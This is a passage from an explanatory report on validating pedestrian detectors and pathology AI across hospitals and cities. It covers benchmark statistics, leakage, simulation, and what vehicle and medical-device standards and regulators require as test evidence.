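### More hospitals than WILDS

The tissue-slide dataset in WILDS covers five hospitals but uses only one for testing. Even when Koh and colleagues repeated the same training with different random choices, accuracy at that hospital varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. They warn developers not to fit their methods to the test hospital.

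A newer benchmark, PathoROB, tests foundation models, large networks that turn a slide into features for other programs to use. It covers 34 medical centres and 28 types of tissue or cancer. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the benchmark's robustness index, which is high when the slides with the most similar features share a tissue type and low when they share only a hospital. The index therefore measures how strongly the features encode the hospital, a likely shortcut, which a score at a new hospital does not measure directly.

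The index grew out of *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which evaluates ten models. All ten strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from, and classifiers built on them tended to confuse cancer types when the slides came from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 models on PathoROB and found scores between 0.463 and 0.877, with none fully robust. Correcting stain colours and features together didn't eliminate the loss of performance across hospitals.

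In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the index of every model tested by 0.05 to 0.37, bringing scores to around 0.9. The paper also includes a test that crosses factors by changing the scanner or the stain separately from the tissue.

PathoROB is a clear improvement on testing at a single hospital, but it doesn't directly test a safety claim. An index of 0.9 means that tissue type mostly outweighs the source hospital in the model's features. A hospital considering the model would still need to know how many tumours it misses, and the index can't be converted into that number.

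### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the pedestrian detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the detector misses once, the bound is about 4.7 / n, so the test would need roughly 47,000 trials.

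A good detector can fail the version of the test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it will average 1.5 misses in 30,000 trials and has only a 22% chance of making none. The developer can plan a longer test that allows a few misses, but has to decide this in advance, because extending the test each time the detector fails would eventually let a bad detector pass by luck.

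Video frames are a tempting source of trials because a camera records so many. But a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one frame is probably still missing in the next. If each scene has m frames and the correlation between errors within a scene is ρ, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent trials. With 100 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 frames count as 30,000 / 50.5, or about 594. With no errors, the bound on the miss rate per frame is then 3 / 594, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the target. Reaching the target would take about 15,000 scenes. The developer also has to estimate the correlation from earlier tests, because a test without errors gives no information about how errors cluster.

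In the example claim, each pedestrian, rather than each frame, is a trial. If each of the 300 scenes shows one pedestrian, there are 300 trials, and the bound is 1%.

Every condition with its own threshold needs its own trials. If it was raining in a tenth of 30,000 error-free trials, the upper bound on the error rate in rain is 3 / 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Testing every combination of four kinds of weather, two kinds of street and three camera heights gives 24 conditions, which require 720,000 trials at 30,000 each.

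The number of cities tested also limits the safety claim, and more trials in the same cities can't remove that limit. Suppose the system would fail the test in a share q of all cities. The chance that it passes in all of five randomly chosen cities is (1 − q)⁵, which is 5% when q is 0.45. So passing in all five shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system would fail in at most 45% of cities. This assumes that the result in each city is correct, which would itself take tens of thousands of trials.

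| Randomly chosen cities, all passing | Share of all cities that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The same calculation applies to hospitals. A system that passed at the one test hospital in WILDS could still fail at up to 95% of hospitals. If it passed at 34 hospitals, the figure would be 8%, provided they were a random sample. But research hospitals that share their slides are probably unusual, and car companies tend to test where the roads and laws are favourable. The formula doesn't account for this, so the real uncertainty is larger.

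### Mistakes in the benchmark itself

Some systems use an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that a car can slow down or a doctor can take over. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested one on scanned documents. The detector should have ranked memos, the "unseen" class, as less familiar than the other documents, but its AUC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

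The model had trained on memos, and the examples that defined "familiar" included them too. The detector was therefore right to treat memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error. When Balachandran retrained the model from scratch without memos, the AUC rose to 0.911. Removing other classes instead gave scores between 0.818 and 0.891, so the low score had come from the benchmark.

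Balachandran also proposes a test for this kind of leak. A simple classifier given the labels can separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the model learned that class in training, while detectors without the labels do badly. This pattern appeared in 18 of 20 settings with a deliberate leak and in 1 of 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard pairs of datasets, it appeared only with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to their similar classes. Standard pairs of separate datasets therefore seem mostly free of this fault. The risk is greater when someone splits a single dataset into "seen" and "unseen" classes.

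This leak made a detector look worse than it was. A leak in the pedestrian test would more likely make the detector look better, and perhaps nobody would investigate a good score. Someone outside the development team could catch the simplest leaks by comparing the test set with a list of every city and recording in the training data.

A benchmark with correct data can still give the wrong answer because of its mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose detector A finds 99% of well-lit pedestrians and 60% of badly lit ones, while detector B finds 97% and 75%. If 90% of the test cases are well lit, A finds more pedestrians overall (95.1% against 94.8%), but if only half are, B finds more (86% against 79.5%).

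Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks for language models and AI agents. They placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far, on average, one would have to move them to spread them evenly. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the distance was at least 0.10. How much this distorts a comparison depends on how quickly the difference between two models changes with difficulty:

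error in the measured difference ≤ L · W

Here W is the average distance, and L is the most the difference between the models can change per unit of difficulty. If W is 0.10 and L is 0.2, the benchmark could misstate the difference by up to 2 points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps in the scale. If a benchmark has no questions within some range of difficulty, a model can get better or worse in that range without its score changing, even if the test is repeated many times. A driving benchmark might have such a gap if it included no pedestrians between 20 and 30 m away on unlit streets.

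These figures don't come from studies of perception benchmarks, so they may not apply here. An even spread is also only a default for when nobody knows the right mix. To estimate the overall miss rate for the pedestrian claim, the benchmark should use the mix of pedestrians the car will meet on the road. Since most of those pedestrians may be easy to see, the benchmark should also include additional hard cases and report the results for them separately.

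### Conditions nobody sampled

Randomly sampling encounters from real driving helps a benchmark include conditions its designers forgot. A condition present in 1 of every 10,000 encounters has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 30,000. But a single encounter during a power cut, for example, provides very little evidence of how well the detector works when the street lights are off.

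Let u be the share of encounters in conditions absent from the test. The overall miss rate is

(1 − u) · (miss rate in tested conditions) + u · (miss rate in untested conditions)

The test data don't constrain the last term, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. If u is 1 in 1,000 and the detector misses everyone in the untested conditions, the overall miss rate is about 11 in 10,000, even if the rate elsewhere is exactly 1 in 10,000. No benchmark can rule this out without an assumption linking the untested conditions to the tested ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable and compare them to a scientific theory, which can pass many tests but never be proved.

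A developer can narrow the safety claim to the tested conditions and program the car to stop or hand over control outside them. This works well for conditions that the car can identify, such as snow or an unfamiliar city. For unfamiliar objects or lighting, the car needs an out-of-distribution detector, but the test of that detector also includes only the unfamiliar examples that somebody thought of.

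### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce conditions that are too rare or dangerous to collect on real streets. Hallyburton and colleagues describe a dataset generator built on CARLA in which the user sets the weather, the traffic, and each sensor's type and position. The software can rerun the same intersection with only one of these settings changed, and it labels the objects automatically. Two example datasets, nearly a terabyte in all, took less than an hour to make.

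Simulation can cover every combination of camera, place and weather, and supply 30,000 independent encounters for each, both of which would be expensive to do with real data. If a detector fails whenever a simulated camera is 50 cm lower, engineers can check for that weakness on a real car.

Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a simulator contains only what its programmers included. The roadside detector that learned a game engine's texture also did very well on simulated test images. Even careful rendering can change a detector's behaviour. BEVDet lost about 20 points after training on SUV images redrawn from their original viewpoint. Automatic labels can also be wrong. CARLA doesn't directly provide data on whether a building hides a pedestrian, so Hallyburton and colleagues' software infers this from depth measurements.

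A million error-free simulated encounters would give an upper bound of 3 in a million, but only for the miss rate in the simulator. The bound on the real rate would be

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + largest plausible difference between simulation and reality

To estimate that difference, one can recreate real test drives in the simulator and compare the results. But if the real drives contain only 300 independent encounters and no misses, the real miss rate could still be nearly 1%. The comparison then can't confirm that the simulated miss rate is within 1 in 10,000 of the real one, however large the simulated test is. Simulation is more useful for deciding which real conditions to test next. For example, a few hundred real drives on wet, unlit streets are more informative if the detector has already performed poorly there in simulation.

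## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

A developer who followed all of these steps would do more than the main standards and regulators require. For road vehicles, the main ones are the voluntary standards ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, and the United Nations rules on automated driving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted guidance for medical devices. The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of product. None of them explicitly requires a test on data from cities or hospitals that supplied no training data, and only the FDA's draft recommends one.

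| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Test on independently collected data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022, voluntary | Developer's choice |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, voluntary | Developer's choice, with reasons |
| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023, voluntary | Developer's choice, which an independent assessor reviews |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted June 2026 | Developer's choice, though No. 185 adds tests that an assessor selects |
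| FDA draft guidance | Draft since January 2025, not binding | Recommended |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Test data must be representative, but may come from the same collection as the training data |

### What a design domain leaves out

The vehicle rules all start from the operational design domain. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing these domains, divides them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic).

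A design domain describes road conditions but doesn't specify the test data. "Dry city streets in daylight" fits both Karlsruhe and Phoenix, so a developer could test every listed condition with recordings from Karlsruhe alone and not discover that American cars are longer. Naming the cities would help if the developer then tested in each of them.

The first UN texts contain no common vocabulary for design domains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists this vocabulary among the topics the UN working group has left for later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most new vehicles sold in the United States, sees little benefit in adding detail beyond ISO 34503. It argues that manufacturers already have a reason to define domains precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate. That incentive works only if somebody checks that the validation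 covers the whole domain.

### Three voluntary standards for vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. The newer ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation, as when the KITTI-trained detector drew boxes too short for American pickups.

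The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known scenarios, the developer looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and tests the system in them. The developer must also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed, for example through long road trials or randomised simulation. To release the system, the developer must argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

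ISO 21448 lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough to show that the system stays within that limit. A developer could therefore meet a target of a million kilometres without a dangerous error by testing only around Karlsruhe. If the design domain includes Phoenix, a careful reviewer should reject that evidence, but the standard has no fixed rule about which cities to hold out for testing.

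ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, comes closest of the three to treating dataset bias as a safety problem. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among experts than a full ISO standard.) Developers use the system's safety requirements to work out what the data must contain, then look for gaps in coverage and for errors from collection and labelling. They also have to keep test data separate from training data, but it is up to them to justify how separate, so one developer might hold out recordings and another whole cities.

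UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard's long checklists set out what the argument must address, including training data quality and what the vehicle does when it leaves its design domain. An independent assessor reviews the argument, but the standard does not require the vehicle to pass a driving test.

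UL 4600 also requires developers to monitor whether the safety case's assumptions hold in use. If the case assumes that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the fleet's records show a higher rate, the developer has to revisit the case. Monitoring can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, but only after vehicles have encountered them, and only if another sensor or a person notices the pedestrian the detector missed.

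### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It voted on two versions because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists one version as UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition of approvals.

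Adoption in Geneva does not by itself bind American carmakers. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each country in the 1998 agreement begins its own process for taking all or part of the text into national law, and can notify the forum if it decides it cannot. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts it at roughly a month after adoption, but an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects January 2027. The later date is more plausible for No. 185, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object.

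Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), that it drives at least as well as a competent human. They present evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads in a safety case. They also need an audited safety management system and must report on performance after deployment. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

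No. 185 does include confirmatory tests. In an explanatory proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission says the assessor chooses the scenarios based on the type of system, its design domain and its safety case. The assessor may run them in simulation. These tests give the assessor some independence, but a condition missing from both the safety case and the simulator would probably be missing from the confirmatory tests too.

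The evidence required depends largely on how assessors interpret the rules. The working party responsible for them was still reviewing a guidance and interpretation document in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Medical devices in the United States

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific about where test data should come from. It was still a draft in July 2026, and FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance.

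The draft uses "validation" differently from most machine learning papers. The FDA uses the term for the final check that the device meets the needs of its intended use, and treats data used for tuning as part of development.

The draft says that, in general, test data should come from different sites from the development data, and developers should have no access to the test data. It considers a single site generally inadequate for showing that the data represent the intended patients, and says at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". Testing at separate sites is a clear improvement on a random split, but three sites is a small sample. By the earlier calculation for cities, a device that passes at three randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 63% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence.

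Companies that use foreign test data have to explain how the patients, the disease and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because they can be more sensitive to peculiarities of the data.

The draft asks companies to list compatible input devices, describe the scanners and imaging settings used to collect their data, and break down results by site and by equipment, such as camera brand. It doesn't specifically recommend testing on a scanner model that wasn't used to collect the training data. A company could therefore test at three new hospitals that all have the same scanner as the development hospitals.

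The breakdown may also be imprecise. Under the draft, companies aren't expected to include enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result unless they make a specific claim about that subgroup. If a device finds 18 of 20 tumours in images from one brand of scanner, its sensitivity there is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

The FDA's examples of shortcuts include a dataset in which all the diseased cases were imaged with the same instrument, and a ruler in photographs of melanoma. The agency notes that such a cue is particularly hard to find when it also occurs in the test data, as the chest X-ray studies showed.

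Companies must also name the dataset they used for any pretrained model, which makes it easier to check whether the model was trained on images from the test hospitals. They set their own success criteria in advance and justify them clinically, so the draft has no universal pass mark.

Monitoring after sale could catch later changes, such as a hospital replacing its scanners. But the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, which shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

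### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must check the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

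A developer who sells a diagnostic system in Spain after training and testing it only on German patients would therefore need to justify that choice. But pooling Spanish and German scans and splitting them at random into training and test sets could satisfy the Act's wording. A model could then score well partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, as Zech and colleagues' networks did. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, which rules out testing on the training images but doesn't require test data from elsewhere.

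Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings. The Article doesn't set a minimum score or list which shifts to test. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmark development, and technical standards are meant to supply much of the detail.

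These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as some biometric systems, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2024 text put medical devices in the second group.

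Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems in vehicles covered by EU type-approval laws from most of the Act, including Articles 10 and 15. The two Articles may still influence cars indirectly, because the Commission has to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

### Flexible requirements or fixed tests?

American carmakers argue for flexibility. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the UN rules, but in its comments on the draft it asked regulators to set the safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It argued that automated vehicles and the conditions they are designed to operate in are too varied for one procedure, and it objected to simulation requirements that covered the qualifications of individual staff. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also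 prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

The Alliance wants carmakers to be free to choose how they meet a standard, but it also wants the standard to set definite criteria. It complained that the draft gave no threshold for "sufficient" validation and no baseline for a "competent and careful human driver", and it asked for objective metrics based on scenarios. One reason is that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

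They have a point about how much evidence is enough. The draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which no finite test could confirm.

The EU and China have gone further towards fixed tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) lists ten groups of tests for fully automated vehicles, seven on a track and three on the road, including tests of lane keeping and lane changing. 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that China's national standard adds standardised test scenarios to the approach in the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published the standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

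Fixed tests let regulators compare vehicles. They also prevent manufacturers from choosing only easy conditions. But developers can train for a published scenario, much as they could train on LAION-C's distortions, and a good result then reveals little about how the vehicle would perform on unfamiliar streets. A safety case can be tailored to one vehicle's weak points, but the company that writes it also selects the evidence, so an assessor has to notice what is missing.

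A regulator could instead specify how the test data must relate to the training data, without specifying what the test data contain. For example, it could require testing in cities that are absent from the training data. This rule would work for both delivery robots and lorries, and the regulator wouldn't have to announce the cities in advance. The FDA's draft takes roughly this approach with hospitals. The main objection is cost, especially for a small company or for a rare disease that only a few hospitals treat, where holding out one hospital could remove a large part of the training data.
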